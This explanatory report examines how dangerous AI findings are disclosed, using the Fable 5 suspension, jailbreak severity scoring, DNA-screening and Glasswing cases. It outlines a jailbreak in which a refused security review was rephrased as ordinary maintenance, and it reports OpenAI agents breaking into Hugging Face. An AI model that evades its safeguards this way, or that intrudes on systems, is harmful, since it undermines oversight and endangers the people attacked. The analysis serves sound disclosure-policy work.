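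Britain was, unsurprisingly, among the first countries told. GCHQ has shared code-breaking work with the NSA and its predecessors since the 1940s, and Britain and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada and New Zealand. No other ally has publicly described a briefing. The EU's AI rules would not have given its member governments a right to one, because the models were unreleased and nobody had been harmed. Other governments, such as Germany's or Japan's, may have been told privately or may have learned from the news.

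Even a well-informed ally can reach a different view of the urgency. The NSA told its audience to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own by mid-2027. According to Martin, the NCSC left its timetable unchanged, and the most important British systems are due to finish by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. He said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The difference may only reflect the audiences, since the NSA was addressing military and intelligence networks and the NCSC a whole country. But a government outside the group told first would want to see the evidence if two trusted agencies gave it different dates.

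That request is reasonable given the money involved. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving US federal systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7 billion over a decade, not counting national security systems. An ally that brings forward similar spending on the NSA's word has to trust the agency's competence and motives, and after the Snowden leaks several European governments had doubts about its motives.

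The United States has selfish reasons to tell its allies early, because it shares secrets with them and a foreign spy can go after a shared document on whichever government's network has the weakest encryption. But telling allies means more people would know, and many allies have code-breakers who might prefer to exploit the weakness. Separating the advice from the details of the attack would reduce these risks. Advice to replace certain algorithms by a certain date reveals little, so every ally could receive it on the same day. Only governments with experts who can check the attack, or with systems that need special treatment, would have to see how it works.

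That order should not depend on where the finder is. If UK AISI had found the weaknesses while testing an American model, the British government would have decided when to tell the US government. The two countries' institutes avoided this problem in 2024, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together and could see the results at the same time. A standing agreement among several allies to share serious findings within a few days would extend this shared access to cases where only one of them did the testing.

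The NSA's proposed clearance rule could work against any such agreement. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could find their own work classified at a level that barred them from reading it. AI companies employ such people around the world, and Geo News reports that the companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. An allied government might then need Washington's permission to learn what one of its own citizens had discovered.

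## How can an early report cause an overreaction?

An overreaction does more harm than the evidence at the time suggested it would prevent. Caution that later proves unnecessary is therefore not always an overreaction. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear was largely mistaken, but the delay was not an overreaction, because it did little harm and nobody could yet rule out the danger. The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is harder to defend.

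An official deciding whether to keep a model offline for another day can compare the cost of that day with the harm it is likely to prevent. Staying offline is an overreaction if

*C* > *p* × *f* × *H*

where *C* is the day's cost to users and the developer, *p* is the chance, on current evidence, that the finding is as serious as the finder fears, *H* is the harm attackers would then do in a day, and *f* is the share of that harm the suspension would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day offline costs $20 million, *p* is 20% and *H* is $500 million. If the suspension would prevent half the harm, it is worth $50 million a day, and officials should order it even though the finding will probably turn out to be minor. But if attackers can do nearly all the same things with other models, *f* might be only 2%. The suspension is then worth $2 million a day and costs ten times that.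 Much of the argument over Fable 5 was really about *f*.

### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and officials had not objected, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the model's safeguards and told Anthropic.

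Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on Thursday 11 June. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models because cyberattacks threatened the financial system. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about it the same day, but stressed that the hacking skills of every company's frontier models worried him. Amazon gave officials its report that evening. By Friday morning at least five other companies, which Axios did not name, had also contacted senior officials.

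Accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had no warning before the government demanded that it fix the jailbreak or remove the models. By Anthropic's account, the demand came in a 1 p.m. call that gave it 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, formally placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter did not give details of the security concern either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

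Under the standard the government applied, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it, even if that person lives in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, even one who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved", but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think are impossible to build. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline.

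### What the bypass gave an attacker

Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty pioneer, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they rephrased the request as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, because people who repair software have to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

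Moussouris was well qualified to judge. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, restricted "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered people reporting flaws to vendors abroad, and she was part of the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. However, Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

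Anthropic argued in its own defence that weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could take offline. If that is right, *f* was close to zero for everything in Amazon's report.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities and said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That may be true of the models as a whole, but it does not address Anthropic's comparison, which was about what this technique had extracted from Fable 5.

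The officials could have made the better argument that Amazon's researchers tested the bypass on flaws they already knew about, so the results could not show whether it would also help someone find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. There was also some reason to doubt the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic replied in general terms that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its agreement gives that claim some support, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

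A short pause would have been defensible on the Friday. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic itself had repeatedly called Mythos-class hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Officials could not yet know whether Amazon had found a way to access those skills. But they could have learned much of what they needed by running the same code through other models, which should take days at most. Anthropic had told them on Friday that other models could do the same.

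The order was also much broader than the finding, which was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That jailbreak gave nothing new to the trusted partners who already had Mythos 5, but taking Mythos 5 offline stopped them from using it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Unless officials had evidence they have not published, the suspension became an overreaction within days, and suspending Mythos 5 because of the jailbreak was hard to justify at all.

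### The price of the repair

Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The second prediction was more accurate. Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique over 99% of the time but produces more false alarms.

Anthropic has not said how many more innocent requests the new classifier flags. Even a small error rate can affect many people, because innocent requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 ten million coding requests a day, 1,000 of these use the reported technique, and the new classifier wrongly flags one extra innocent request in every thousand. It would block 990 of the requests it was built to stop and about 10,000 extra innocent ones. If Moussouris is right about who asks for this kind of help, many of the 990 would be harmless too.

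When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes false alarms less annoying, since the user still gets an answer. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a request to Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks that was switched to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the demonstration, so the new classifier probably did more to end the dispute with the government than to hinder attackers.

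Anthropic can loosen an overly broad safeguard later. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, accepting false alarms so that it could release the model weeks or months sooner, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow more harmless questions. But it accepted new false alarms from its cyber classifier while officials were keeping the model offline, and any engineer who now proposes to relax that classifier has to consider how Washington would react.

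### Did the order of disclosure cause it?

Amazon told Anthropic first, as is customary in software security. But Anthropic had the report for two days at most before officials heard about it, and the two companies had not agreed on how serious the finding was. Officials first heard of it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about another subject. He then repeated it to the treasury secretary, who could not be expected to know what weaker models can do. Jassy also said that every company's models worried him, but this had no visible effect on the order, which restricted only Anthropic.

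The calls from other companies may have made the evidence look stronger than it was. Officials had good reason for alarm if six companies had each found a different bypass, but they had only one independent report if five of those companies were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's. If, for example, one bypass report in ten is serious, and a serious flaw is twice as likely as a minor one to prompt a given company to call, six independent calls would raise the chance that the flaw is serious from 10% to about 88%. A single report would raise it to only about 18%, however many people repeated it. CNAS describes researchers at several companies as having jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak. Nobody has published enough to settle which account is right.

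If Amazon had sent the report to CAISI first, the government would have heard even earlier, but from people who could reproduce the result and compare it with other models. In the cryptography case later that year, companies took their findings to the NSA and CAISI, and officials confirmed the discovery before warning the public. Bitcoin's fall suggests that some people still overreacted, but the officials at least knew what they were responding to. An early report to the government is therefore less of a problem than one that reaches a powerful official before anyone has checked it.

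The government had other grievances against Anthropic besides the jailbreak. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win regulations that favoured it. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic went to court over the label.

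A dispute then arose over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company later said it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off the firm's access when asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggested that the order may already have been prepared.

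The order fits this dispute better than it fits a jailbreak. A ban on foreign users is a natural response to worries about a suspected Chinese connection, but it would not stop an American criminal from using the bypass. Officials may also have used export controls because they lacked a better tool. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the powers Lutnick relied on were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. No law gave officials a simple way to pause one model for a few days while somebody checked a report.

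Other evidence suggests that the jailbreak prompted the controls. Officials let the launch go ahead on 9 June, acted the day after Jassy's call, and lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a classifier against that technique. They also blamed the company's response to the report. A senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, said its handling of the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Anthropic probably added to the frustration by releasing Fable 5 a week after Executive Order 14409, before the review the order called for was in place.

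The call to the White House most likely determined when officials acted, and the earlier disputes made the action harsher. If a different company had been involved, the same call might have led to a weekend of testing. Without the call, the NSA might still have won restrictions on foreign access to Mythos, but Fable 5 probably would not have become unavailable to American customers that week. A finder cannot repair a bad relationship between a government and a developer, but it can include a comparison with other models in its report. It can also get the developer's assessment, or record where the two disagree, before an executive mentions the finding to anyone in power.

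### A severity scale for jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it is developing with its partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A scorer first rates capability gain, the attacker's advantage over existing tools. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds points for breadth, ease of weaponisation (for someone who already knows the technique) and discoverability. The total sets the level, which scorers can raise, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower.

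Anthropic uses the Log4j flaw to illustrate capability gain. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the result would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding might score as follows, depending on whose account of it is right.

| Criterion | On Anthropic's account | On the officials' account |
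|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models do the same | High, because the public gets Mythos-level skills |
| Breadth | Not needed | Medium or high, because one approach worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Low or medium, because it took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not needed | High, because a programmer could stumble on it |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

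The top row of the scale identifies the test that would settle the dispute, which is whether the bypass gets anything out of Fable 5 that other available models cannot provide. On 12 June, that question could have given officials and Anthropic something specific to work on. The published evidence favours CJS-0, but a careful scorer would have tried the technique on harder flaws than the ones Amazon used before settling on that score.

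Anthropic's method measures each jailbreak against what other models can already do, so if five companies' models can all help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them scores zero. Each company can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, and nobody has to fix the danger they create together. This problem will grow as models improve. Suspending one of the five models would achieve little, but that is a reason to tell all five companies and the likely victims, not to file the report as informational.

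The draft also doesn't specify who should score the reports. At present the developer scores reports about its own product. The first rule of its scale gives the lowest possible rating to the finding that had just shut down that product. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic plainly benefits from it. Resilient Cyber compares self-scoring to letting software vendors maintain their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer an independent body to do it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws.

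CNAS proposes a standing government process in which CAISI and the NSA would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on models from across the industry and judge their severity. CNAS's own scale rates a jailbreak by how universal it is, whether it works for single exchanges or long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could reproduce it. Depending on the score, the response would range from a patch, to identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. Running the same test on every company's models would provide the comparison that was missing in June. But the NSA had reportedly been lobbying for controls on Anthropic, and CAISI answers to the secretary who signed the order. Officials and the developer could each submit a score to an outside panel, which would publish the reasons for any large difference.

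Even an agreed score would not be enough for officials to decide what to do. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems, and the draft scale does not take this into account. US agencies had a similar problem with software flaws. For years they set repair deadlines largely by severity scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but CISA has since replaced that approach with one that also considers, among other things, whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The jailbreak scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it would not help anyone judge a bypass that unlocked advice on making a pathogen.

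Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them. The developer would still normally learn first, but officials would hear about a jailbreak from people who had already started to assess it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides which jailbreaks are significant.

### When people stop believing warnings

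After enough false alarms, people may ignore a real one. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Security teams face a similar problem. In 2013, software at the US retailer Target flagged the malware that thieves were using to steal about 40 million customers' card numbers. Staff looked at the alerts and decided they did not need immediate action.

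In June, a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of much the same thing, telling Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access "rather than dismissing as isolated". Anthropic had some grounds for confidence. It expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and those reported to it so far had produced harmless answers or minor findings. It also appears to have been right about Amazon's. But officials could not tell whether a company that called a report minor had tested it properly or was just used to hearing that its safeguards had failed.

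The suspension may have made people less willing to report dangerous capabilities and to believe such reports. Security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, some without reading the paper, and they may be quicker to doubt the next official warning about a model. An Amazon engineer said employees joked that the company had "snitched", and researchers who heard the joke may hesitate to report a more serious finding.

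Recipients can guard against both overreacting to reports and dismissing them by requiring much less evidence to test a report than to suspend a model. If only one report in 50 is serious, someone who ignores them all will be right 98% of the time but may miss the one that leads to a disaster. Testing a report like Amazon's takes a few specialists, several models and perhaps a weekend, so a developer or an agency can test dozens that turn out not to be serious. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The government has not described an equivalent team, so a cabinet secretary may again hear about a jailbreak from an executive before anyone has tested the report.

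## When should the public or outside defenders be told?

While Anthropic and the government argued over Fable 5, the programmers who used it to repair software could only wait. In other cases, outside defenders such as DNA synthesis firms and software maintainers have to act. A finder can warn them privately or tell everyone at once. The choice depends largely on whether the defenders can act before an attacker does.

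### What early publication can achieve

Early publication lets people protect themselves when the developer will not fix a flaw. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a flaw in Claude's desktop extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's assistant to other programs. An attacker could exploit it without the user clicking anything, and Anthropic declined to fix it. Users who heard about the flaw could remove the extensions. If the finders had waited for a patch before publishing, those users might never have known about it.

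Publication also pressures slow developers, as full disclosure did in the 1990s, and it pressures governments. Outsiders could not question the NSA's request to pause cryptography research until journalists reported it. Once people know that a dangerous capability exists, legislators can ask an agency why it has not warned those at risk.

Outsiders can catch mistakes too. In 2025 OpenAI's tests missed that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* suggests that outside experts might have spotted the problem. The article also cites an independent analyst who read OpenAI's biological test results for an earlier model, o1-preview, and could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst could raise this doubt only because OpenAI had published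 the results. In contrast, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. The public usually has to wait for an announcement. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using the first version of Mythos by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

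*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, goes further and argues for releasing the models themselves sooner. It warns that if companies use much stronger models internally than anyone else can see, a few people could gain enormous power, or lose control of a model, before society understood what was happening. It also argues that people learn what a model can do mainly by using it, and that giving access to only a few partners misses most of the benefit. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it rates the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low. However, an attack like WannaCry would disrupt dozens of hospitals and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. Publishing test results early would provide much of the public awareness the essay calls for without giving attackers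 the model.

### Announcing a danger without the instructions

Testers should not publish everything they find when attackers could copy a method that nobody can block yet. For example, if a prompt gets weapon instructions from a model whose weights anyone can download, neither the developer nor the public can stop people from using that prompt. The tester should leave it out but can still report that the model gives such instructions and how good they are.

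Announcing a dangerous capability early is usually safer than announcing an unpatched software flaw. When a developer says that its unreleased model can break into networks, attackers learn that such a model is possible, but they still cannot use it without access. An AI agent may be able to find a software flaw from a rumour, however, so naming the vulnerable program could be almost as risky as publishing the exploit.

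A finder who keeps the details secret can still create a record of the finding. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the company does this for software flaws that its models discover. Anthropic writes a document describing the flaw and how to reproduce it, then runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Recovering the text from the string is impractical, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. Anthropic posts the string in a public ledger while the flaw is secret and normally releases the document when the embargo ends. Anyone can then hash the document and check that the result matches the posted string.

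An evaluator could do the same with a report of a dangerous capability. The string would later prove that nobody had rewritten the report, but not that the report was correct or that the developer had received it. Proving the timing would also require a reliable record of when the string appeared. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, complains that the dates in Anthropic's ledger are misleading because Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches.

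*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recommends a classified channel between AI companies and the US government for biological findings. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, notes that companies and agencies already have ways to share warnings about cyberattacks but none for biological risks. Sharing a finding that could help someone make a weapon may break export-control laws, so staying silent may be a company's safest legal course. The centre she proposes would offer some legal protection and write less sensitive versions of its reports for people without security clearances.

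Those less sensitive versions would need to contain enough information for defenders to act on. Firms that make DNA to order operate in many countries, and most of their staff could not get an American clearance. In 2023, two Microsoft researchers found a weakness that only these firms and their software suppliers could fix.

### How Microsoft disclosed a gap in DNA screening

Scientists who want to make a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. The company checks who the customer is and compares the order with known toxins and pathogens. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft discovered that freely available AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. The new versions might still have been toxic, but the researchers did not make any of them.

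The Paraphrase Project researchers told the screeners first. Telling the makers of the design tools first would have achieved little, because the tools were already public and working as intended. Microsoft Research describes the sequence in a podcast with four of the participants.

| Date | Who was told | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, two large synthesis firms | Thousands of redesigned sequences to run through their screening software |
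| Soon afterwards | A few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office | A confidential paper on the results |
| Over the following months | A response team that included synthesis firms and makers of screening software | The material they needed to develop and test a fix |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group | An account of the weakness, details of the patch, and directions to the updated software |
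| December 2024 | The public | A preprint that left out sensitive details |
| October 2025 | The public | A fuller paper in *Science*, with the riskiest material available on application |

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that its team was willing to tell people who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Secrecy would not have kept the method from them for long, and many of them could help repair the software. Being able to repeat the experiment does not make a person trustworthy, so this rule works best among people whose employers and work are already known.

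Participants give two different figures for how long the fix took. Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. That first patch dealt with versions of ricin, the toxin in the original study. The team then expanded its tests to 72 proteins to check that the approach worked more widely. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work before a patch went to synthesis companies worldwide.

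Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* that up to 100% of the redesigned ricin sequences escaped detection before the patch. Some programs caught far more of the wider set of proteins than others. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the patches greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work, and that the updated programs caught about 97% of these on average.

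Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) concluded in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, that the patched software is effective against today's widely used design tools. They expect it to become less effective as those tools improve, and they want screeners to develop ways to recognise what a protein does, however unfamiliar it looks.

The researchers spent much longer deciding what to publish than making the first repair. Some experts told them to publish everything so that other people could build defences, while others warned against revealing anything. For each piece of data, the team compared what a malicious reader could do with it to what that reader could already do with public tools, and published the data if it added little. Peer reviewers at *Science* still wanted details that the team had withheld.

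The solution was to put the riskiest material in three tiers, which the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls. One tier contains the redesigned sequences, another adds whether the screening software caught each one, and the last contains the code. Applicants must state their affiliation and why they want the material. IBBIS gives its reasons when it turns someone down, and the applicant can dispute them. *Science* accepted this arrangement, so other researchers can check the work without the data being public. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that some scientists who had read vaguer warnings about AI and biology found this one more convincing because it included data.

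Publishing first would have been a serious mistake here because ordinary people cannot screen DNA orders. An announcement in October 2023 would have helped attackers for at least a week or two without protecting anyone. The case for secrecy was weaker after July 2024. Synthesis firms outside the industry consortium may have had to wait for the preprint in December to learn that they needed an update. They could have learned this in July from a short public notice that didn't describe the method.

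### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic gave defenders a head start on a much larger scale with Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026. The company announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, but gave only selected organisations access to it. About 50 partners were using the model in the first weeks, and Anthropic later added more. The partners could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model.

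This worked well for companies with many engineers. Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026) notes that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its Firefox browser. In a May update, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches.

Anthropic also did its own search of open-source software and reported the flaws it found to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic's figures for 2 November 2026 show what happened to those findings, but a review by VulnCheck counted fewer repairs than Anthropic did.

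| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so some of them may be false alarms. It had not yet reported many of the flaws the outside firms had confirmed, because it lacked the staff to handle them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the bottleneck as the company's human capacity to check findings.

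VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get a repair rate of 0.6%. That is unfair to the maintainers, because it counts flaws that nobody had told them about. Of the findings Anthropic reported, they had patched about 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. The 4% figure is probably too low, because VulnCheck also found 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

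VulnCheck also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to 1,670 in two months, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own findings, so most of the increase is not evidence of rediscovery. Garrity's earlier review for VulnCheck is better evidence, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

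In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) agrees with part of VulnCheck's criticism but adds that the ledger leaves out repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. The public figures therefore measure Glasswing's results where repair is hardest.

### Why early notice did not clear the backlog

The backlog is large even by Anthropic's figures. Maintainers had about 1,500 reported flaws left to fix in late May and almost 4,500 by early November. They patched about 100 a month in between. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix those flaws, even if nobody reported another. Some reports will turn out to be wrong or trivial, which would shorten the wait, but maintainers have to read them to find out.

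A maintainer with a four-year backlog gains nothing from hearing about a flaw a month earlier, and someone could steal the report before the maintainer gets to it. A publication deadline does not help much, because many of these maintainers could not work faster. Aspen Digital (2026), part of the Aspen Institute think tank, reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Poor reports make the queue longer. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the first 34, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had not decided on the other nine. Anthropic reports a much higher accuracy of 94%, but that figure covers only findings the outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer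 already knew about or sees no reason to fix.

Maintainers could start with the worst flaws if they trusted Claude's severity ratings. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the two most serious grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there.

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but someone who knows the software still has to check the patch.

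Users then have to install the patch. Luta Security treats this as a second bottleneck and cites a Verizon report in which attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches in 2025. Most of the flaws they used already had a patch. Aspen Digital reports that organisations now take a median of 43 days to deal fully with flaws that attackers are known to be using, up from 32.

VulnCheck counts only two of the 442 published flaws as exploited so far, and questions whether Glasswing's discoveries were as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. The low count is encouraging, but most of the 442 became public only after maintainers had been able to fix them, so it is weak evidence of what attackers could do with the thousands still waiting for fixes.

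In October Anthropic began letting maintainers request scans of their own software. This is a sensible change because maintainers can ask for a scan when they have time to deal with the results. However, they also take over the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms, as Stenberg found.

### Who was left out of the early group

Anthropic had good reason to start with companies whose software millions of people use, since one fix at Microsoft protects far more computers than one at a local hospital. But the hospital still has to install the patch and watch for intruders. Aspen Digital argues that the US government has put more effort into restricting models than into helping critical infrastructure operators, many of whom have never done this kind of security research. It wants CISA to give these operators training and worked examples along with tools, because people who cannot judge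 a model's output will gain little from access to it.

OpenAI agents running on unrestricted models broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could download and run themselves.

Anthropic has since widened access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. More defenders can now search for flaws, so maintainers should expect more reports.

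### A government tester publishes its results

Governments can warn outside defenders about a model without giving them access to it. On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which names three OpenAI models and describes how they performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network.

Zero Energy is the institute's hardest test of this kind. Its designers reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity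 test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

The institute published the weaknesses of its test along with the result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models a head start. A reader who saw only a headline about the five-hour break-in could easily conclude that any customer can now hack any company. Because the institute had published the test conditions, journalists could correct that impression within days.

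The institute's public summary does not describe the weaknesses the models exploited. Customers also cannot get these models without safeguards, so an attacker with an ordinary account could not simply repeat the test. If the models found flaws in real products during the test, the makers should hear about them privately first, but that is no reason to keep the overall result secret.

Publishing the results mainly helped people who run networks, because OpenAI already knew that its models were powerful and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The test showed that a carefully designed network was not enough by itself, though a company cannot tell from it whether its own security team would have stopped the model.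 Companies can begin checking how quickly their staff would notice an intruder.

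## How do leaks, delays and overreaction weigh against each other?

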